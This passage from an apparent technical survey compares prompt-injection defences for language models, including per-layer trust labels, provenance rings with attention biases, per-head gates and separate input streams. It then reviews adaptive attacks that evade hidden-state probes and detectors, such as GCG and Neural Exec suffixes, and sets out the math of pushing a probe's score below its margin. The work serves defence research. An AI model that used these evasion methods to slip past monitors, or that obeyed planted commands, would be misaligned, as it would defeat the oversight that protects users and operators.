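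Attention also blurs the label by mixing tokens of different origin. Pant and colleagues split what a token collects through attention into a trusted and an untrusted part, but the token receives only their sum. Suppose user tokens have a trust coordinate of $+1$, web tokens have $-1$, and attention passes that coordinate on unchanged. A token that puts 40% of its attention on the user's request and 60% on the insulation page receives a trust coordinate of $-0.2$. That number doesn't show which part of the content came from the page.

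### A new vector at every layer

The method that Kariyappa and Suh propose, AIR (Augmented Intermediate Representations), gives each layer $\ell$ its own table $S^{(\ell)}$ with one learned vector per privilege level. If token $t$ has level $c_t$, the layer works on

$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + S^{(\ell)}[c_t].$$

The model adds one more vector after the last layer, before it predicts the next token. The three levels are instructions (from the system or the user), data, and the model's own reply. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 coordinates, so the method adds $33 \times 3 \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.4$ million parameters, or about 0.005% of the model's total.

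In the earlier three-dimensional example, a layer that copied tone onto the trust axis moved the attacker's "send" from −1 to 0.5. Adding the untrusted vector again would move it to −0.5, which is on the correct side of zero. A large enough update from the layer would still leave it above zero, because AIR adds to the trust coordinate instead of setting it to a fixed value.

Kariyappa and Suh compared AIR with special delimiters and with segment embeddings added only at the input, using the same training for all three. They first trained base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary tasks. They then trained the models on tasks with planted commands, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, using correct answers as examples. DPO adjusted only small add-on matrices and, like the training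 of the learned delimiters, made the correct answer more likely relative to the one that obeyed the planted command.

Static attacks didn't distinguish the three methods. All kept attack success rates at or below 1%, but undefended models already resisted at least 96% of these attacks. AIR did clearly better than the others only against white-box attacks. This result is consistent with the label fading through the layers but doesn't establish it, because AIR also has 33 times as many label vectors as the input-only method and can fit each to its layer. Using a probe to measure the label's strength at each layer would test the hypothesis directly.

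AIR's effect on ordinary answers depended on the training method. AlpacaFarm uses a judge model to compare answers with those of an older OpenAI model. On this benchmark, AIR mostly scored close to a model without labels, although Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.2% with supervised fine-tuning. On the SEP benchmark, the DPO versions had the best separation and utility. With supervised fine-tuning, the utility of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B could drop below that of the unlabelled model.

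### Provenance-Aware Transformers

AIR tells each layer what class a token belongs to and leaves the model to learn what to do about it. The Provenance-Aware Transformer of Zhang and colleagues also restricts which tokens can influence which. It has four classes, called rings:

| Ring | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt |
| 1 | The assistant's own earlier tokens |
| 2 | The user's input and other content the application permits |
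| 3 | Untrusted outside content |

At the input, the model adds an origin vector for the token's ring $r_i$, much like a segment embedding, but multiplies it by a learned scale $\alpha$:

$$x_i = E_{\text{token}}[t_i] + \alpha\, E_{\text{origin}}[r_i].$$

The scale $\alpha$ starts at 0.1, and training can raise it to keep normalisation from shrinking the label. The scale is redundant in principle, since the origin vectors could grow longer instead, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a single number is easier to adjust during training.

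The main component is a bias on attention. In a standard model, the score between a reading token $i$ and a token $j$ that it reads depends only on their hidden states, through a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$. The new model adds a number that depends only on their rings:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the two vectors. The matrix $B$ has 16 entries, which all layers and heads share. At the start of the second training stage, 14 of them are zero. The other two, for assistant and user tokens reading untrusted text, have a large negative value $-\delta$.

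Blocking attention from the assistant's tokens to the page stops the assistant from taking in the page's content directly. The user's tokens must be blocked too, because a user message that follows the page could otherwise pick up its content and pass it to the assistant. System tokens need no bias as long as the system prompt comes first, because tokens can't attend to later ones. If an application inserted a second system message after a web page, the page's content could reach the assistant through that message, unless training had changed the entry of $B$ for system tokens attending to the page.

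Suppose a token in the assistant's reply reads three earlier words, with content scores of 2 for the user's "summarise", 2 for "loft" on the insulation page, and 3 for "send" in the hidden command. The softmax function turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Without a bias, the weight on "send" is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^2 + e^2 + e^3} = \frac{20.1}{34.9} = 0.58.$$

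With a bias of −4 on untrusted text, it is

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^2 + e^{-2} + e^{-1}} = \frac{0.37}{7.89} = 0.05.$$

| Word | Source | Score | Weight | Score with bias | Weight with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| summarise | user | 2 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.94 |
| loft | web page | 2 | 0.21 | −2 | 0.02 |
| send | web page | 3 | 0.58 | −1 | 0.05 |

The user's word now has nearly all the weight, but "send" still has 2.7 times the weight of "loft". The bias suppresses the insulation advice, which the user asked the model to summarize, as strongly as it suppresses the command.

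A fixed bias also has less effect on long pages. If 20 user tokens and 2,000 page tokens all have the same content score, the page gets 99% of the attention without a bias and 65% with a bias of −4. Reducing its share to 1% would take a bias of about −9.2. Zhang and colleagues tune $\delta$ but do not publish its value.

### Teaching the model what the rings mean

Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples with ring labels: 80,000 conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 8,000 school mathematics problems and 5,000 coding tasks. This stage lets the model regain its general abilities with the new components in place.

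Two extra loss terms shape the origin vectors in this stage. Writing $e_0$ for the system vector and $e_2$ for the user vector, they are

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \left(\frac{e_0 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_0 \rVert\, \lVert e_2 \rVert}\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{auth}} = \max\big(0,\ \lVert e_2 \rVert - \lVert e_0 \rVert + m\big).$$

The orthogonality loss pushes the two vectors towards a right angle, and the magnitude loss makes the system vector longer than the user vector by at least a margin $m$. If the vectors start from random values in thousands of dimensions, they are already almost perpendicular, so the orthogonality loss changes them little. Neither loss involves Ring 3, the class that matters most for a hidden command.

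The second stage trains the model to ignore injected commands, using 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contain an injection. As in SEP, each injection is a request whose answer would show that the model had followed it. Zhang and colleagues had Claude write short contexts and a reference answer for each, then inserted commands in nine attack styles at random positions. The target answer was the same with or without the command.

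In these examples, only the planted command is labeled Ring 3, and the text around it stays in Ring 2. The label therefore marks exactly the words the model should ignore, and the model can answer correctly without anything from Ring 3. In a real application, the command's location isn't known in advance. The simple policy Zhang and colleagues suggest for deployment would put the whole insulation page in Ring 3, and they acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate content too. They propose finer rings for outside material that the model has to use, but someone would still have to decide which material to trust.

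### Static attacks and the ablation

On three test sets that differ from the training data, static attacks on the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters succeeded at most 0.03% of the time. Judging from its percentages, one of the sets, DataSentinel, has only 58 attacked cases, so the true success rate there could be as high as about 5% even though no attacks succeeded.

Much of the improvement came from the training data. On PI-Attack, a set of classification tasks with planted commands, the same fine-tuning without rings reduced attack success on Llama 3 8B from 21.3% to 2.3%, and adding rings reduced it to 0.03%. The rings made a larger difference on Mistral 7B, where fine-tuning alone reduced attack success from 43.6% to 17.8% and adding rings reduced it to 0.03%. On SEP, which resembles the training data, attack success after fine-tuning stayed below 1% with or without rings. If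 the other test sets also label only the planted command as Ring 3, the comparison is uneven, because only the model with rings receives a label marking where the attack is.

To find out which component protects against attacks, Zhang and colleagues set the attention bias to zero in the trained model and kept the origin vectors. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for the original model, followed by the rate for the Provenance-Aware Transformer without its bias.

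| Model | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 40.2% → 29.5% | 33.8% → 45.8% | 84.5% → 96.6% | 3.3% → 11.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% → 72.0% | 21.3% → 77.8% | 24.1% → 89.7% | 17.2% → 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% → 69.4% | 34.8% → 70.6% | 84.5% → 98.3% | 10.9% → 39.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% → 8.1% | 43.6% → 12.2% | 51.7% → 94.8% | 35.9% → 32.9% |

Attack success returned to between 8% and 98%, and in 12 of the 16 cases the model was easier to attack than the original. Every token still had its origin vector, so the embedding alone didn't protect these models.

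Embeddings alone may still be able to protect a model, because the ablation removed the bias only after training. During training, the bias kept attention on untrusted text low, so the models were under little pressure to learn another way of ignoring that text. Removing the bias exposed them to commands they had barely attended to before, which may explain why most became worse than the originals. A fair test would train one model with only origin vectors and another with only the bias, but the ablation includes neither. Wu and colleagues did train models with only segment embeddings and found some benefit.

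Skipping the first training stage left attack success almost unchanged, at no more than 0.13% on the three unfamiliar test sets. The orthogonality and magnitude losses belong to that stage, so low attack success doesn't depend on them.

### What the rings cost in ordinary use

The first stage was essential for good answers to ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each model's answers to 805 general requests with those of the original model, and corrected for answer length. A win rate of 50% means the two models' answers are equally good.

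| Model | Same training, no rings | Full design | Without stage 1 | Stage 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 57.1% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.1% | 48.8% | 28.7% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 60.9% | 29.4% | 62.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 42.7% | 17.8% | 56.5% |

The full design is close to parity for SmolLM2 and Llama and above it for Qwen, but Mistral falls to 42.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to a fragility in Mistral, and the other columns support that explanation. The same training without rings did more damage, while stage 1 alone did none, so the second stage is the likely cause and the rings seem to have limited the harm.

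On Llama, the rings reduced the win rate by about 9 points relative to the same training without them, a drop that is missed if the comparison is only with the original models. The test also consists of general requests, so it doesn't measure how well the model can summarise or search a document in Ring 3, which matters more for an assistant that reads web pages.

### A separate gate for each attention head

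A single bias treats every attention head alike, although heads do different jobs. Some help the model follow instructions, while others copy names or look up facts. *Heads of Security* (HoS) gives each head its own table. It sorts tokens into three channels: trusted (system, user and the model's own text), untrusted (tool outputs) and template (the chat markers). The bias for a token in channel $c_i$ reading one in channel $c_j$ is

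$$\log \sigma\big(g_{c_i, c_j}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g_{c_i, c_j}$ is the learned table entry.

Adding this to the score multiplies the token's weight by a number between 0 and 1 before the final division. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. With nine entries per head, that makes 46,080 numbers in total. Training adjusts these numbers and leaves the model's own weights frozen.

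The same work tested how much the separate gates matter by replacing them in gpt-oss-20b with one untrained setting for all heads. The table shows results on AgentDojo with attacks present.

| Gates | User's task completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |
| Uniform, mild | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| Uniform, stronger | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| Uniform, strongest | 22.6% | below 0.4% |

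The strongest uniform setting reduced the weight of tool text to about 4% of normal before the final division, equivalent to a bias of −3.3. At this setting, the agent failed most of its tasks, and on a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, it completed only 2.7%. The shared matrix in Provenance-Aware Transformers may cause similar failures, although those models could adapt to their bias during training and gpt-oss-20b could not.

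With learned gates, Llama 3.3 70B completed 58.5% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks, compared with 53.7% for the original model. The success rate of static attacks fell from 23.1% to 0.9%. On AgentDyn, however, task completion without attacks fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. The gates had little effect on standard knowledge test results, but in those tests the whole prompt carries the trusted label. When every token an attention head attends to has the same gate value, the division cancels it, so these tests can hardly detect a loss in performance.

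Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. With only that minority's gates on, gpt-oss-20b warned the user about 28.2% of injections in a set of emails, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 3.1% with all the gates on. A model that barely attends to a hidden command is less likely to obey or report it.

The gates also changed the perceived role of tool text. Using probes designed by Ye and colleagues, the researchers found that HoS made gpt-oss-20b's tool outputs easier to recognise as tool text across layers and lowered the user score of planted commands. They trained the probes with tool text already in the untrusted channel, so part of the improvement may come from the probes detecting the gates' effect on the hidden states.

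### Hard masks and other variants

Replacing $-\delta$ with minus infinity makes the attention weight exactly zero, regardless of the page's length or content. Pant and colleagues prove that a model with one shared pipeline cannot guarantee that disguising or re-encoding untrusted text will never change a decision such as whether to use a tool, but their theorem does not cover hard masks of this kind.

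Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, builds such a mask and states a theorem that lower-trust tokens cannot affect the hidden states of higher-trust ones. But the published rule is backwards, since it lets high-trust tokens attend to low-trust ones and blocks attention in the other direction. The theorem therefore can't explain the reported attack success rate of 0% on 346 prompts. Reversing the rule would still not protect the reply, because generated tokens take the lowest trust level they have encountered. After the model processes a web page, its reply would have the page's trust level and could attend to the hidden command.

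*Adaptive orthogonal role‐aware transformer for robust instruction alignment* (Yoon, Kim and Kim) leaves the input embeddings unchanged. At each layer it adds a learned re-encoding that preserves lengths and angles, like the fixed rotation Zverev and colleagues apply at the input, and an attention bias that depends on the role. On the BIPIA benchmark, this design lowered the success rate of commands planted in text from 13.6% to 2.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

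Attention multiplies each token's value vector by a weight, so a developer can also change the vector instead of the weight. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this without training. Their method finds attention heads in which low-priority text influences the first word of the reply more than high-priority text does. In those heads, it scales up the stored value vectors of the high-priority text and scales down the others. In controlled conflicts between roles, this raised compliance with the higher-priority instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%.

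### Separate streams

All of these designs keep a web page and a request in a single sequence. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) splits that sequence into parallel streams, one for each role. At every step the model can read a token from each input stream and write one to each output stream, so it can begin answering while the user is still typing. Each stream $s$ has its own position counter and a learned vector $e_s$ that the model adds to every token in that stream.

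The streams are not isolated from each other. A token at step $t$ can read every token from earlier steps, whichever stream it is in:

$$M_{(s,t),(s',\tau)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau < t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The stream identifies the speaker to the model but doesn't limit what the speaker can influence. In that respect, it resembles segment embeddings more than a mask. Su and colleagues suggest one-way reading between streams as future work.

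For the security tests, they trained two small base models on ordinary Alpaca tasks with no attacks, once with separate streams for system, user and assistant text and once with everything in a single stream.

| Attack set | Qwen2.5 7B: single stream | Qwen2.5 7B: separate streams | Qwen3 4B: single stream | Qwen3 4B: separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, indirect injections | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
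| TensorTrust, direct injections | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf, extracting a secret | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

Streams nearly halved the success of indirect injections, and the models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before or better. But more than 40% of those attacks still succeeded, and the secret in Gandalf remained almost unprotected. The stream vector, the position counters and the layout all changed together, so it is unclear from the comparison which of them helped. The attacks labelled indirect also arrived in the user's stream, so the application would need to give outside text its own stream to separate the insulation page from the request to summarise it.

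## Attacks on classifiers that read trust from hidden states

Probes on hidden states can score close to perfect on held-out text, but that score is an average over text that nobody wrote to fool them. An attacker needs only one string that the probe misclassifies. The attacker wants the model to obey the hidden sentence on the insulation page as if the user had typed it. If the application runs the role-mismatch detector, the attacker also needs the probe to classify every token of the page as tool output.

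### The margin of a linear probe

Let a probe give each hidden state the score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where a positive score means "user" and a negative one means "tool". A positive score inside a tool message raises an alarm, so the attacker has to push it below zero. Moving the hidden state from $h$ to $h + \delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. For a move of a given length, the largest possible drop is $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, when $\delta$ points directly against $w$. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a move of at least

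$$\lVert \delta \rVert = \frac{s(h)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

This distance is the probe's margin for that token.

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of about size 1, so its length is about 64. Each weight is $1/64$ or $-1/64$, which gives $w$ a length of one, and the score is 3. Shifting every coordinate by 0.05 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by

$$4{,}096 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{64} = 3.2,$$

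from 3 to −0.2. The probe now reads the token as tool output, although each coordinate has changed by only about 5%. If the shifts had random signs, most would cancel, and the score would typically change by 0.05. Held-out text varies in many ways, but nothing steers that variation towards the boundary.

An attacker controls the text and not the hidden state, which the model computes from the input vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of the tokens. If the attacker changes these by $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, the first-order effect on the score is

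$$s' - s \approx \sum_i g_i \cdot \Delta_i, \qquad g_i = J_i^\top w,$$

where the matrix $J_i$ describes how $h$ responds to small changes in $e_i$. The gradient $g_i$ indicates which way to change token $i$, and the small effects of many tokens add up.

A construction by Edelman and colleagues illustrates how a guarantee for ordinary text can fail against chosen text. In one setting of their two-layer model, the model infers a message's role by averaging a small score per token, positive for words more common in user text and negative for words more common in tool text. If the tokens are a random draw from one role's usual vocabulary, and stray attention elsewhere is small enough, the probability of inferring the wrong role is at most

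$$e^{-n\mu^2 / (8M^2)}.$$

Here $n$ is the effective number of tokens in the average, $\mu$ is their expected score in the right direction, and $M$ is the largest score any token can have. With $\mu = 0.4$, $M = 1$ and $n = 600$, the bound is about 6 in a million. But an attacker who picks the tokens can make each one score slightly in the wrong direction, and the model then gets the role wrong every time.

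An attacker's options also depend on which tokens the probe reads. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so $g_i$ is zero for every later token. Text placed after the hidden sentence therefore can't change the probe's scores on that sentence. The role-mismatch detector uses the highest score in the message, so an attacker would have to change the sentence or the text before it to evade detection. A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt lacks this protection, because every token on the page can influence its score.

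### Searching over tokens

An attacker can shift every pixel of an image slightly along the gradient, and the first-order formula stays accurate because the steps are small. In text, replacing one token with another moves its input vector a long way, so the gradient predicts the effect only roughly. The attacker also cannot try every string, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about $10^{102}$ strings of 20 tokens.

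Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements, runs the model on some of them to measure their real effect, keeps the best and repeats. The search can stall far from the best string, which makes a failed attack hard to interpret. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, used GCG to find a 20-token suffix meant to strengthen prompt injections. They optimised it on 20 attacks and added it to 280 others. Qwen3-4B obeyed 10% of those attacks with the suffix and 28% without it. Stronger searches now exist, such as the one *Heads of Security* took from an automated research run, so a defence that survived plain GCG may not survive them.

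### Adaptive tests of detectors

Several defence papers report attacks optimised against their own detectors. These detectors look for injections, signs that the model will obey an injection, or harmful requests. None of them reads a trust class, so the results apply to role probes only by analogy.

*PIShield* (2025) has the most favourable result. Its linear probe reads the last token's hidden state at one layer and separates clean prompts from injected ones. The researchers gave the attacker full access to the model and the probe, and used GCG to minimise

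$$-\log(1 - p_{\text{injected}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{reply}},$$

where the first term is small when the probe reads the prompt as clean and the second is small when the model gives the reply the attacker wants. They ran 100 rounds of search on 100 samples from each of four datasets, with $\lambda = 1$. The probe missed between 0% and 2% of the resulting attacks. The researchers suggest that the two goals "may be inherently contradictory". The miss rate alone can't establish that, since it doesn't reveal whether the optimised injections still worked, and a longer search or a different $\lambda$ might have found a way past the probe.

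Wen and colleagues got a much less favourable result with a probe placed where it should have been hard to evade. They had Qwen3-4B act as a company's customer service agent and collected runs in which it obeyed an attack. In each of these runs, they replaced the last prompt token's hidden state with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. Up to layer 18 this rarely changed the outcome, but at layer 24 of 36 it made the model resist about 90% of the time.

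A probe at layer 24 separated attacks from harmless queries with similar vocabulary (AUROC 0.993). It also caught every attack under five kinds of disguise, such as replacing letters with digits, which reduced a layer-1 probe's detection rate to 13.3%. Wen and colleagues then used GCG to find a suffix that lowered the layer-24 score while the model kept complying. At a 5% false positive rate, the suffix reduced the share of attacks caught from 100% to 47.5%. The probe's resistance to disguises, which are static attacks, did not predict this drop. Detection by a separate classifier that reads only the text barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 60.0%, so the suffix exploited that particular probe and did not make the injection look harmless in general.

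Qin and colleagues tested BASIS, their pair of attention probes for injection and obedience, by attacking each probe in turn with GCG and with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that keeps the text fluent. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, one sentiment task and one prompt template, with 50 attacks per condition.

Of the four attack conditions, only GCG against the probe that predicts obedience got past BASIS. The model would have obeyed 45 of the 50 injections, and BASIS let 12 of those through, for an attack success rate of 24.0%, compared with 0.6% for ordinary attacks. In the other three conditions, the model would have obeyed 98–100% of the injections, but BASIS blocked all of those. With only 50 attacks per condition, zero successes are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

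*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector of harmful requests that averages its score over the whole prompt and triggers a defence when the average exceeds a threshold. A suffix optimised without gradients cut the detection rate from 100% to zero and raised attack success from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same as with no defence. But the suffix lowered the score only to −7.7, still above the scores of harmless prompts. Moving the threshold from the probe's default midpoint to a level set on harmless prompts restored detection to 100% without changing the false positive rate.

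A second version gave most of the weight to the harmful part of the request. It still caught every attack after 200 rounds of searching for a new suffix, and its median score barely changed, from 45.7 to 46.0. This is expected because the gradients for later tokens are zero. The test did not cover attackers who rewrite the request or put text before it.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, also tested a probe that reads the first few tokens of the reply to catch attempts to get past safety training. A note added in November 2026 withdraws support for all the paper's experimental results, including those for probe-aware attacks, because of errors in the evaluation code. The errors do not affect the theoretical argument that a defence will miss any attack whose hidden state falls within a harmless reference if it intervenes only when the hidden state at one layer looks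 unlike that reference. This is nearly true by definition, and it does not show whether such attacks can still control the model.

### Whether evading the probe weakens the attack

Role probes might be harder to evade than general injection detectors. If a model obeys a hidden instruction because it represents the instruction as user text, and the probe measures that same representation, an attacker who lowers the probe's score also removes the model's reason to obey. If the probe measures something that only correlates with obedience, the attacker can lower the score without making the model less likely to obey.

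There are intermediate cases. Suppose obedience depends on a score $v \cdot h$, the probe reads $w \cdot h$, and both vectors have length one, with cosine $c = w \cdot v$. To lower the reading by a margin $m$ without changing obedience, the attacker needs $w \cdot \delta = -m$ and $v \cdot \delta = 0$. The shortest such move is

$$\delta = -\frac{m\,(w - c\,v)}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}.$$

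With a margin of 3, the attacker needs a move of length 3.1 if the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, 6.9 if it is 0.9 and 21.3 if it is 0.99. Evasion is impossible only at a cosine of exactly 1. The conflict is therefore weak unless the directions nearly coincide, and a probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee that they do. The three accurate directions that Balp-Straffon and colleagues found were far from parallel, so at most one of them could be close to whatever the model was using. Some attacks also avoid the conflict, because a model can follow instructions in text that it correctly represents as tool output.

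Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, provide indirect evidence about which readings are tied to obedience. They ran five methods on two open models, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout, and split the injections by whether the model obeyed. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group from the harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen3.6-35B: obeyed | Qwen3.6-35B: not obeyed | Gemma-4-26B: obeyed | Gemma-4-26B: not obeyed |
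|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for recent exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe (how much text reads as "system") | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concepts the model may be about to express | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, the role probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless text better than it distinguished failed ones, as expected if perceived role contributes to obedience, though the difference was small on Gemma. PIShield, by contrast, was worse at distinguishing successful injections than failed ones, which is hard to reconcile with an inherent conflict between evasion and effectiveness. A plausible reason is that blatant wording is easy for the probe to detect and for the model to reject. But the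 successful and failed groups contain different attacks, so these figures can't establish how changing the reading of a single attack would affect its success.

A model can also recognise an injection without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps at which a probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B. At 47.0% of those steps, the model noted the risk in its reasoning but still failed to act defensively. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap in agents. Their probes detected an injected tool output perfectly from the first layer, but probes for whether Mistral-7B would obey it reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another. Replacing a single token's hidden state changed the agent's behaviour no more than a random change of the same size.

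Research on jailbreaks suggests that attacks may get models to comply in many different ways. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether 35 kinds of attack would succeed on five open models. The probes were accurate on familiar kinds, but they often did worse than chance on a kind left out of training. Changing hidden states along the linear probes' directions also had a smaller and less reliable effect than changes guided by non-linear probes. If prompt injections are as varied, an attacker whose usual method is detected could switch to one the probe may miss.

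The direct evidence against a forced conflict comes from the two successful GCG attacks, which lowered the detectors' scores while the models still obeyed. Neither attack settles whether the conflict exists for role probes. Wen and colleagues placed their probe at a layer with a strong influence on obedience, but trained it to tell attacks from harmless queries. Changing eight directions at that layer had most of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state (81.0% compared with 90.5%), and the probe may have relied largely on other directions. In favor of a conflict, the steering experiment with user and tool declarations suggests that something closely related to perceived role affects obedience, but its vector did not come from a role probe.

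### A test that would decide

Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that attackers can optimise inputs so that a monitor on hidden states classifies them as harmless, but they did not test their probes against such inputs. Ye and colleagues left the use of role probes as detectors an open question. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, some attacks adapted to the model's replies, but the attacker never saw a detector's score. Edelman and colleagues' main comparison of detectors used held-out injections, which were not optimised against the probe.

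Tests with fixed attacks can greatly understate a system's vulnerability. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 30.66–95.41%. These attacks targeted the agents and involved no probes, but there is no obvious reason why fixed attacks would be a more reliable test of probes.

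Researchers could test whether a role probe reads the variable that governs obedience by optimising the same command many times, each time keeping the probe's user score below a different ceiling, and recording how often the model obeys. If it does, the model should obey less often as the ceiling drops, however long the search runs, much as it did at lower user scores in Ye and colleagues' experiment. If the probe reads only a correlate, a good enough search should keep obedience high at every ceiling.

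A weak search could also produce a falling curve, so the experiment needs two positive controls. These should show that the same search can achieve each goal on its own, lowering the user score in one control and producing obedience in the other. If it can do each separately but never both together, even with a much larger budget, that would be good evidence that the two goals really conflict.

If the search finds attacks that the model obeys despite a low user score, the next step would be to train a new role probe on different text and run it on those attacks. A high user score from the new probe would mean that the model still represents the command as user text and that the attack exploited an error in the first probe. Developers could then retrain or combine probes, but they would have to repeat the attack against the result. A low score from every new probe would suggest that the model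 obeys for some reason other than perceived role, in which case a better role probe would not help.

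## Attacks on models that are given trust labels

A role probe infers a token's role from hidden states, so an attacker can try to make it infer the wrong one. With segment embeddings, AIR, ASIDE and Provenance-Aware Transformers, the application supplies the trust label along with the text. The hidden sentence on the insulation page therefore keeps its web label however the attacker words it, but the attacker can still look for a wording that the model obeys despite the label.

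### White-box results

Kariyappa and Suh's comparison is the most useful because it used the same training and the same attack for delimiters, segment embeddings and AIR. They took 208 tasks with outside data, planted a command to print a fixed phrase, and put 100 random tokens in front of the command. GCG, a gradient-guided token search, then replaced those tokens to make the phrase more likely. Each search ran for 200 steps against DPO-trained models and 50 against models trained with supervised fine-tuning. They calculated the success rate from the probability that the model assigned to the phrase.

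Zhang and colleagues attacked a Provenance-Aware Transformer built on Llama 3 8B. They used GCG and Neural Exec, which optimises text on both sides of the planted command. They ran the attacks for 2,000 steps, searching for text that would work across two test sets rather than tailoring an attack to each input.

| Source | Model and training | Attack and steps | No defence | No token labels | Segment embeddings | AIR or rings |
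|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Suh | Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | GCG, 50 | 77.5% | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Kariyappa and Suh | Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | GCG, 200 | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Kariyappa and Suh | Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | GCG, 50 | 99.5% | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Kariyappa and Suh | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | GCG, 200 | 99.5% | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Kariyappa and Suh | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | GCG, 50 | 99.5% | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
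| Kariyappa and Suh | Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | GCG, 200 | 99.5% | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, supervised | GCG, 2,000 | 50.71% | 3.19% | not tested | 1.44% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, supervised | Neural Exec, 2,000 | 48.44% | 19.69% | not tested | 1.56% |

For Kariyappa and Suh, "no token labels" means a model with delimiters. For Zhang and colleagues, it means the same fine-tuning without rings.

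Attacks on AIR succeeded least often in all six comparisons. Kariyappa and Suh report a 1.6- to 9.2-fold reduction in success rate compared with the next best method, but their figures for Llama 3.1 with DPO (4% and 2.8%) give only a 1.4-fold reduction. Segment embeddings, which label every token at the input, did not always beat delimiters, and did worse on Llama 3.2 3B with both kinds of training. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to DPO cut the attack success rate against delimiters on Llama 3.1 from 77% to 13%, even though the attacker had four times as many steps against the DPO model.

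In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate under GCG from 50.71% to 3.19%, and the rings lowered it by less than 2 points more. The rings made a much larger difference against Neural Exec. The paper's running text gives different Neural Exec figures, a fall from 47.81% to 0.87%, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

These attack success rates can only be compared within a paper, so 1.44% for rings and 2.8% for AIR don't show that rings are safer. Text that has to work on many inputs is harder to find than text for a single input. Even with no defence, 2,000 steps of GCG succeeded only about half the time in one paper, while shorter searches in the other succeeded almost always against the two larger models. The papers also define success differently. Kariyappa and Suh look for one fixed phrase, while Zhang and colleagues check whether the reply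 matches the answer to the injected task.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) separately tests models trained without attack examples. The GCG attack succeeded 79.33% of the time against delimiters, 63.94% against plain text formatting, 38.46% against segment embeddings and 37.02% against the paper's own method. These percentages are consistent with 208 test cases, so the difference between the last two is three cases.

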